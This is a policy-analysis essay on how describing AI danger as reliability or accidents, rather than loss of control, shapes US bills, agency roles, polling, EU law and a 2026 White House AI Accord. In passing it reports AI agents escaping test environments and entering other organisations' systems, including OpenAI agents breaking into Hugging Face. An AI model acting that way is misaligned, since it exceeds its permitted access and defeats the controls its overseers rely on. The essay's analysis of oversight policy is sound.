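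The September bills listed in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) follow a rough pattern, in which remedies that resemble product regulation drew support from both parties more easily than a ban did. Bills on audits and risk assessments, NIST guidelines for AI agents, and a "kill switch" each had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. The proposal to ban superintelligence came from Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat. The kill switch fits the pattern less well, because people usually want one for fear of losing control. AP also found some Republicans joining Democrats in proposals to slow AI development.

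Officials who describe AI danger as a matter of accidents can still blame someone for them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley described AI agents as a product like any other and said that if a recklessly made one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he took no position on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, because he did not know. He objected to executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame for it, and he opposed giving them an antitrust exemption or a part in writing the rules. Treating AI danger as a reliability problem while holding developers responsible put Hawley at odds with much of his own party, as Krishnan (2026) observed in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After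 ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, offers a version that Vance's side might accept more readily. Brian Jackson expects "normal AI accidents", a term adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however many safety devices they have. Such failures reduce what a country gains from AI, so one that reaches advanced AI first but keeps having breakdowns could fall behind a slower one that manages them well. Safety advocates rarely present their work as a way to win, and Jackson thinks they are missing an opportunity.

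His scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper does not estimate how often such accidents will happen. The argument is still politically shrewd, because an official who cares mainly about beating China can accept it by changing a calculation while keeping that goal.

### Do voters divide over it?

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards and 8% preferred no regulation. Standards also beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. The wording helped the standards option, which promised guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would find the no-regulation option attractive as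 written, and an opponent of regulation would have described it differently.

Party differences were small, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards over no regulation. The questions about losing control divided the parties no more than that. A guaranteed off switch drew support from 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, and 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. If accident language succeeded because it was uniquely nonpartisan, the questions about control should have split the parties more.

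Several things weaken that comparison. The control questions asked people only to agree or disagree, which tends to produce agreement, and the standards option itself mentioned human control. With about 339 Republicans in an online opt-in sample, gaps of five points could be due to chance. The larger gaps appeared where the wording suited one party. Government-led standards did better with Democrats (67% to 61%), while export controls (72% to 61%) and testing for national security (65% to 56%) did better with Republicans.

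The survey also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the president took a side. On 14 September Trump wrote that AI taking over the world "and all other things bad" was a hoax, wording broad enough to include accidents. A valence issue depends on people agreeing that the bad thing exists, and he was denying that it did. Even so, two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives that provides for internal and outside auditors.

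AI then became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through data centres, the warehouses of computers that run it. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had opposed data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026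 Midterms* (2026).

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a pattern that fits Stokes's account. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, while most opponents overall backed Democrats. The Democrats benefited from a view that voters largely shared.

People who disliked data centres were concerned about their electricity bills and local resources, not AI accidents, and many other issues also affected the election. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a Wisconsin poll that found strong opposition to data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Still, Republicans now have a reason to associate any talk of AI's dangers with Democrats, who have a reason to maintain that association.

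### Which choices does the language leave out?

Some critics would say the neutrality was only apparent from the start. *Depoliticisation* means moving a contested choice out of open politics by treating it as a technical matter. In *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools* (2006), the British political scientists Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller argued that this only moves the politics to a place where voters find it harder to follow and politicians find it easier to deny responsibility. Politicians can hand a decision to an arm's-length body, as Britain did when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. They can bind themselves to a rule, such as a fixed exchange rate. Or they can persuade the public that there is no real choice, for example because of globalisation.

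All these tactics have counterparts in AI policy, although Flinders and Buller were not writing about AI. A testing institute operates at arm's length from ministers, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a rule. Saying that nobody favours accidents can persuade people that there is nothing to argue about, even though at least three large questions remain.

A test can estimate how often a system will fail, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer must take part in the testing programme before deploying a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could take part, get very poor results and deploy anyway. The senators don't claim that engineers can settle the matter. The bill openly postpones the decision by giving the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend permanent rules, after which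 Congress would have to decide in public.

Who bears the risk is just as easy to overlook. Jackson measures success by net benefit, the gains from AI minus the cost of its accidents. He says he leaves aside how gains and costs are distributed within a country, and notes that even in his most favourable scenario one part of the population might enjoy the benefits while another suffers the costs. A national total can rise while a town whose hospital lost its systems for a week is worse off. Hawley's proposal is more explicit, since both a company that built the agent recklessly and a user who deployed it recklessly would pay.

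The sharpest disagreement is over who may stop a system. People who all support "AI safety" have given the power to very different hands.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who could stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Nobody on the strength of a bad test, though a developer that stays out of the programme may not deploy |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
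| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | The Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Congress in advance, by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new agency exists |

The Commerce Secretary, who also promotes American business, would have to act before the harm, while the Homeland Security Secretary would act afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. That would take power away from governors and legislatures that already have it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

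### What can opponents do with shared ground?

Someone who has tried to pass a law may find the criticism naive. Legislators rarely agree about how much risk a society should run, so if they had to agree on that first, they would rarely fund a test. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Hawley doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity, and Blumenthal doesn't need to convince him, because both want the systems tested. The test results might later change one of their minds, which a debate about extinction in 2025 probably would not have done.

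There is some evidence of this. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose priority is catastrophic risk, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. He thought that part of the debate could move quickly. Eleven bills from a cross-party package had passed the House Science Committee by then, though none had reached the House floor.

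Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate with signatories ranging from Common Cause and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, which are reliability remedies, but they also wrote of "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and insisted that government, not companies, must set the standards. Raising extinction and the question of who decides did not break up the coalition, though its members don't have to win elections.

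Legislators have found it harder to keep the issue nonpartisan. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and its requirements for audits and incident reports caused little disagreement between its main authors. After the election, Trahan began to rework it. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for companies that use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

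## Why does it fit what agencies already know how to do?

Whichever version of the FRONTIER Act Congress might pass, it would have to be carried out by agency staff who already have other work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson described how such people react to new work in *Bureaucracy* (1989). davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed the book on LessWrong, concluded from it that people in an agency mostly want to keep doing what they already do, even when something else would bring them more power, contrary to the stereotype of the empire-building bureaucrat.

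Wilson argued that official goals, such as promoting the country's long-range security and well-being, are too vague to give staff specific tasks, so staff work out what their agency is for from the work they do every day. When most of them share and value that understanding, the agency has what Wilson called a sense of mission. Staff welcome new tasks that use their existing skills, but they tend to resist other tasks or turn them into something familiar.

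Staff at the Social Security Administration were proud of getting pension cheques out on time, and cheered when their offices began opening on evenings and weekends. Then they had to administer disability benefits, which meant judging whether each applicant qualified. They missed deadlines, morale collapsed and they quarrelled with Congress. The FBI's leaders did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could not solve the drug trade the way they could solve a kidnapping. Officials at the Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

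Wilson's example of workplace inspectors comes closest to AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers both unsafe equipment and slower dangers to health. Its inspectors concentrated on clear but minor safety violations that were easy to write up, and neglected more important health hazards that were hard to measure. Staff told to deal with dangerous AI might likewise accept the whole assignment but spend their time on missing documents and failed tests.

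Senior officials have a further reason to care how a problem is described. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises Wilson's distinction between the "operators" who do an agency's basic work and the "executives" who guard its territory, independence and funds. A problem that resembles an existing task brings money and authority to whoever performs that task. The people who write standards can claim AI danger if it is described as a measurement problem, and the cyber agencies can if it is described as a computer security problem. Wilson also thought executives should avoid tasks that would divide the groups they depend on or make them hostile, and stopping a profitable industry would do that.

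This is a loose theory. Wilson doubted that anything worth calling "organization theory" would ever exist, and someone could explain almost any outcome afterwards as a good or bad fit. The theory is more useful for comparing two descriptions of the same danger, by asking which one gives an agency's staff something they could start on next week.

### Five bodies and what they could do

Five existing bodies appear often in proposals on AI. Reliability framing offers each of them work close to what it does now.

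| Body | What its staff already do | AI task on offer | What a loss-of-control framing would ask that they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develop measurement methods and voluntary technical standards | Write safety standards and test models | Order a company to stop, since NIST is not a regulator |
| US Energy Department | Run national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons and operate some of the world's fastest computers | Run the testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Forbid a model that tests badly, which the bill does not allow |
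| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercept foreign communications and protect classified networks | Measure how much a model could help an attacker | Supervise training inside American companies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defend civilian federal networks and advise utilities, hospitals and local governments | Help others to find and repair weaknesses that AI could exploit | Contain an AI system loose on private computers, since CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies |
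| European Commission | Propose and help enforce product-safety law | Treat risky AI systems as products that must meet requirements before sale | Forbid a company to train a model |

Most entries in the last column are missing legal powers, which legislators could supply. The AI Kill Switch Act would give one to the Homeland Security Department, which includes CISA. Missing methods are harder to supply. There is no accepted test of whether a system much more capable than its makers will keep obeying them, so even a willing agency with full legal powers would have no procedure to teach its staff.

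### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's first attempt to involve the government in testing the most capable models before release relied on existing agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

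Much of the rest is ordinary computer security under tight deadlines. The Homeland Security Department, through CISA, issues directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also works with the Treasury and the NSA to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. People in these agencies would have recognised nearly all of this work before AI became a concern.

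Some administration officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. But both a draft from May and the signed order forbid agencies to treat the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even the voluntary version was in doubt for a while. Trump signed it less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy that he feared might dull America's technological edge, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports.

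The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutional machinery, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. The firm advises AI companies, so it has some reason to stress that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Still, the machinery does make a later mandate easier, because agencies that have run voluntary reviews for a year will have trained staff, secure computers and a routine.

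The order, however, is an awkward example of the reliability framing, because its concern with thieves, criminals and foreign adversaries puts it closer to the deliberate-misuse framing. NSA staff are used to thinking about attackers, so they can assess a model that helps an attacker more easily than one that fails by accident. NIST, where the reliability framing fits best, only advises on the benchmarks. The order does not deal with AI systems that escape human direction, though it was issued before the break-in at Hugging Face. Familiarity helped the misuse framing here at least as much as the reliability framing.

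### A bill for the NSA and a framework for NIST

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would make such reviews compulsory and leave the work with the NSA. As MeriTalk reports, the Commerce Department would write the regulations. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing them or deploying them after a substantial change. NSA reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30.

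Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, which is a good reason to have the NSA test the models. But the NSA's staff would also have to decide whether a commercial product can be released, which would be new to them, because a company could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. They might base these decisions on evidence too secret to show everyone affected. The bill reduces the burden by allowing deployment if the government misses its deadline, so a company could deploy a model that an overworked team hadn't finished reviewing.

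Gottheimer also wants CISA to have enough staff, technology and money to help water systems, hospitals and electric grids. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, roughly $77 million more than the year before. They set aside at least $5 million, about a fifth of one percent, for AI-enabled security testing. An agency whose existing work resembles the problem has a claim on new money, but in this case AI accounts for little of the budget.

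In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, instead proposed that NIST set standards for the most capable models, in a six-point framework without legislative text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that these standards would cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments". Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a Republican's bill to put NIST's AI centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, and her new framework would give this familiar agency a larger task.

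The framework also shows that loss of control can become part of an agency's work if a legislator makes it a topic for a standard. Systems that might improve themselves past their safety controls would get heightened review, and companies would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which an AI develops itself or other models without human instruction. NIST staff could write a form for these reports, but they would find it much harder to decide which test to use and what score would show that such a system is safe. The framework leaves penalties to later negotiation.

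A Democratic committee aide, speaking anonymously, suggested that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a third party might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators and escape. The aide offered these only as examples, and outside groups may well have the better skills. Still, the aide thought people outside government could test the hazard closest to loss of control.

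Both authors picked an agency that their own committee oversees. Gottheimer sits on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, and Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. Legislators know the agencies they oversee best, so the choice may not be selfish. But it does mean that the way the danger is described tends to match the committee in charge of it.

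### Europe's product law

The European Union based much of its AI law on a procedure it already used for lifts, toys and medical devices. Under this system, called *conformity assessment*, legislators set general safety requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer tests the product, compiles a technical file and, for some riskier products, has an independent body check the results. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. National authorities can inspect goods on sale and have unsafe ones withdrawn.

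The EU AI Act of 2024 applies this routine to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Makers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and ensure the systems are suitably accurate and robust. For most of the listed uses, makers assess their own compliance.

Conformity assessment works best when a product has a stated purpose, because testers can check whether it achieves that purpose safely. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's preamble mentions unintended problems of control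 among the dangers to watch for. A new AI Office within the Commission supervises these developers.

European law therefore does address the concern about control, but mostly outside conformity assessment and through a new office. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, all of which are product remedies. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, even though its makers could lose control of it during that period.

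### Committees guard their jurisdictions too

Members of Congress have their own territory. A committee chair controls hearings, usually has the power to demand documents and testimony, and decides which bills reach a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). AI falls under many committees, so several members have proposed a select committee, a special panel for one subject.

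The idea has had support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House's AI task force, was already pushing for it in February 2025, according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025). That December, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, launched a party commission on AI that would work with "committees of jurisdiction", according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* (2025), from Zoe Lofgren's office. The senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee became co-chairs because of their posts.

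*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate policy. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader on 19 November, asking them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. He said it could complement the existing committees. He also asked for independent evaluation of models, protection against cyber and biological dangers, and clear rules for companies. He suggested that senators "consider banning" recursive self-improvement so that AI systems could not advance beyond human control.

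Senators who led committees, or expected to, were cautious about the proposed select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, who wanted "to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, whom colleagues expected to lead the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the plan, although he wants to ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, the Republican who then chaired the Commerce Committee, thought that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Chris Van Hollen, a candidate for leader, supported a joint committee because AI covers so many areas. Chuck Schumer had not stated a position when his colleagues re-elected him leader on 1 December.

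The most direct evidence about turf comes from the House. Jeffries had declined in October to rule out a select committee, but Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. The account is secondhand and does not name the leaders. They could also have a sound objection, because select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, and a new one could slow work that experienced staff have already begun. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* includes AI among the legislative priorities of Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, but does not include her view of a select committee.

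Treating AI danger as a reliability problem suits the existing committee system because it lets members divide AI into familiar pieces. The Commerce Committee can take standards, the Intelligence Committee can take foreign attackers, and a health committee can take hospital software. In the same interview, Cruz expressed hope for bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk, so a chair can take the largest dangers seriously and still refuse to give up jurisdiction over AI. Loss of control is harder to divide, because making the hospital version of a system reliable does little good if nobody can steer the system.

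### A formula that security officials already use

Advocates can also describe AI risk in the terms officials already use to assess other risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing booklet for policymakers, recommends a rule of thumb from national security that treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The booklet is linked to a longer report with the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful AI systems.

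Threat concerns who might act and why, vulnerability concerns where a system could fail or an attacker could exploit it, and consequence concerns the harm that would follow. Security analysts often multiply the three:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that criminals attack a water company, a 50% chance that the attack succeeds, and a loss of $200 million if it does. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million. A repair that halves the chance of success saves $5 million a year on average, which an official can compare with the cost of the repair. The booklet's own example has the same parts, though without numbers. AI makes an attack faster and cheaper for people who already want to attack, complex digital systems give them openings, and a small breach can spread to other infrastructure.

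Loss of control fits this formula badly. The booklet's examples of threats are human actors, "from governments to terrorist groups", and it classes technical faults in AI systems as vulnerabilities. An AI system that pursues its own aims would count as a threat, but an analyst would need to estimate its intentions, which nobody can do reliably. If the analyst lists it as a vulnerability, the record will show a weakness for someone else to exploit and omit the system's own search for a way out.

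Multiplying the three numbers is also a problem when they affect one another, as when an intelligent attacker finds one way in blocked and tries another. The National Research Council made this objection in 2010 to the Homeland Security Department's use of the formula for terrorism. The same objection would apply to an AI system that looks for ways around its controls.

In their booklet, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim advise officials to ask anyone proposing a policy whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI, or an autonomous AI system, and whether the danger is accident, misuse or loss of control. They also ask whether evidence that could change someone's mind will arrive before the chance to act has passed. They designed their recommendations to hold across different views of AI's future. These include better testing, early-warning indicators, independent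 evaluation and crisis response. NIST's AI centre would lead many of the activities aimed at the most capable systems. The recommendations don't include a halt, though the booklet acknowledges that people who expect superintelligence may want "a revolutionary regulatory approach".

### Work that falls to nobody

According to the booklet, many institutions specialise in particular sectors or policy areas, while the risks of AI cut across them. Officials can still assign the parts that match work agencies already do, but the rest may go unassigned, even if nobody decided to leave them out.

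The June order arranges voluntary access to models shortly before release, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill requires a review at about the same point. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review just before release could have come too late. NIST staff can work with companies earlier if the companies agree, but they cannot insist on seeing an experiment.

Automated AI research is another. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Cantwell would have companies report unsafe self-improvement to the government, and Hickenlooper would consider banning it. Neither proposal names an agency to inspect laboratories, decide when research has gone too far and order it to stop.

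davekasten reached a similar problem from Wilson's book. He had believed that governments facing a new threat should move fast and use what they already have. If the people in existing agencies will fight an unfamiliar task even when it comes with a generous budget, he now suspects that governments should first create new agencies whose staff want the job. He gives preparing for possible threats from superintelligent programs as an example of such a task. The European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute show that governments can build new bodies for AI. But davekasten thinks Congress may resist creating an agency even more strongly than agencies resist new work, and he admits that he has no theory of how to change that.

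## What remedies does it bring, and why are they welcome?

How seriously officials take a new danger depends partly on what they would have to do about it. If an adviser reports a problem without a remedy, the boss may be blamed for it later. A remedy that the department can start on next month lets the boss announce that something is being done. Political scientists have explained this link between problems and solutions in several ways, none of which assumes that officials are cynical.

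In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), Deborah Stone argued that people bring a harm to government once they can explain it as something humans cause and can therefore control. She described four kinds of explanation. In an *accidental* story, the harm comes from nature or luck. In an *intentional* story, someone causes it on purpose. In a *mechanical* story, someone also causes it on purpose, but through machines or people following orders. In an *inadvertent* story, people act deliberately but don't foresee or intend the harm, often because they were careless.

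Stone listed machines that run amok as an example of accidental causes, alongside earthquakes and the weather. The reliability framing uses the word "accident" but fits her inadvertent category, because the 2016 definition of an AI accident attributes the harm to poor design. An official can then regulate the designer without accusing anybody of malice. Loss of control is harder to classify. It could be an accidental story about a machine that nobody can steer, but it comes close to an intentional one if the developers knew the danger and carried on. An official who tells it that way is accusing some of the country's largest companies of knowingly risking people's lives.

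John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on interviews from the late 1970s with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport policy. He found that specialists pass proposals around for years before politicians take an interest, and that most are dropped. Those that last are usually technically feasible, acceptable to the specialists' values and affordable. Audits and tests of AI meet these conditions fairly well, since companies already run tests, neither party objects to them in principle, and they cost little compared with training a model. A worldwide pause does badly on all three. Nobody has shown that governments could verify one, it offends people who want to beat China, and it would interrupt a fast-growing business. Kingdon also thought that a crisis could briefly open a "policy window" for proposals that were ready.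 Audits were ready when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a verified pause wasn't.

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen gave a less flattering account in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). Their model describes organisations such as universities, whose members have unclear goals and drift in and out of decisions. They pictured each occasion for a decision as a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. People who already have a solution look for problems it might solve, and the match depends partly on what is in the bin at the time. They explored the idea with a computer simulation, so it is more useful as a caution than as a forecast.

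Solutions were already available in the case of AI. On 13 August 2026, nearly seven weeks before the White House endorsed outside audits of AI companies, Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting firms, expanded its services for checking AI controls (Umesh, 2026, *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*). Deloitte was selling to organisations that use AI, and the timing doesn't show that it influenced the White House, but it does show that auditors already had a service to sell.

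### Two sets of remedies

Treating AI danger as a reliability problem leads to tests, standards, audits, incident reports and *liability*, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Four other remedies come mostly from people who fear losing control of AI. A *pause* stops the training of more capable models for a time. *Licensing* requires a developer to get permission before it builds or releases a model. A limit on computing power caps the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. The fourth is a ban on building superintelligence.

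The table compares them as a government in Washington might see them. The entries are rough judgments about typical versions.

| Remedy | Cost | Can the government undo it? | Does it need a new law? | Who takes the blame if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Low | Easily | Only to make them compulsory | The testers who missed the fault |
| Standards | Low | Easily, by revising them | Only to make them compulsory | A committee, rarely one person |
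| Audits | Modest, mostly for companies | Easily | Only to make them compulsory | The auditor and the company |
| Incident reporting | Low | Easily | Probably, for a national duty | A company that kept quiet, or an agency that ignored a report |
| Liability | Little until harm occurs, then possibly enormous | For future cases | Often not, because courts can apply existing law | The developer or user who loses in court |
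| Pause | Very high | Yes, but companies cannot recover the lost time | Yes, to compel one | The officials who ordered it |
| Licensing | High | Slowly, once an agency and its licence holders depend on it | Yes | The agency that granted or refused the licence |
| Limit on computing power | High | Yes, with the same loss of time | Yes at home, though export controls already restrict chip sales abroad | The officials who chose the limit |
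| Ban on superintelligence | Unknown, perhaps the highest | Yes, though rivals may have moved ahead | Yes, and probably a treaty | The legislators who voted for it |

The two sets of remedies differ most clearly in how they expose officials to blame. If an audit misses a fault, an official can criticise the auditor and order a better audit. A pause exposes the official to blame even when it works, because critics can say that no catastrophe would have happened anyway. Incident reporting fits this pattern less well than the other reliability remedies, since an agency that received a warning and filed it without acting has no excuse.

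Campaigners for a pause reply that the harm they fear is irreversible too, and so large that the cost of preventing it hardly matters. In simple terms, a remedy is worth having if

cost of the remedy < reduction in the chance of disaster × loss in the disaster

Suppose that a year's pause costs $500 billion and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The pause is worthwhile if the disaster would cause a loss of more than $50 trillion, which is less than half of what the world produces in a year. Human extinction would plainly exceed that. If the pause lowers the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the loss has to exceed $50,000 trillion. Nobody can measure the reduction, so this calculation cannot settle whether to pause. The case for a $50 million testing programme requires a much smaller claim, that the programme has a better than 5% chance of preventing one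 $1 billion accident, so an official can approve it without forming any view about extinction.

Safety engineering also includes stricter remedies. Nuclear regulators require a license before anyone may run a reactor, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. An advocate could therefore argue for licensing AI developers on reliability grounds alone. But the version of safety engineering that usually reaches officials who deal with AI omits these stricter remedies.

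Companies could agree to slow down without any new law, but they would risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over AI developers' alleged coordination to "pace" development. The firm thinks even regular meetings to agree on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### The Accord of 29 September 2026

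The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains remedies from the reliability set and nothing from the other. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, the signatories want companies to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended". They commit themselves to four layers of control:

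1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
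4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord's wording on hacking probably responds to recent events. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The Accord treats these incidents, which a campaigner would call escapes, as something a control should prevent, alongside chemical threats.

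National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares the layers to how banks, manufacturers and public companies already manage risk. In an accounts department, the first layer might be a rule that one employee requests a payment and another approves it. Internal auditors then check a sample of payments for the second employee's approval. Outside auditors make their own checks, and directors on an audit committee hear about the failures. In an AI company, the first layer might be software that stops a model under test from reaching the internet. An internal team would check that the software works, an outside evaluator would try to get a model past it, and directors would hear the results.

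Much of this became law for American public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Commerce Department's NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications, has treated financial auditing as a model for AI. It describes how the Act created an overseer for auditors, which must get its rules and budget approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The Accord has the layers but lacks most of that support.

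| | A public company's accounts | An AI company's models under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors check against | Accounting standards that the SEC recognises | Minimum standards for controls, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Who may audit | Firms that register with the overseer and accept its inspections | The Accord does not define this |
| Who sees the result | The board's audit committee and, through published reports, investors | A committee of the board, with no duty to publish |
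| Penalty for cheating | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts | None |

The Accord is voluntary, and no agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they did not commit to supporting such a law.

The companies met members of the president's AI task force again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce, by the same date, a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they are not supposed to enter. They will "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum standards.

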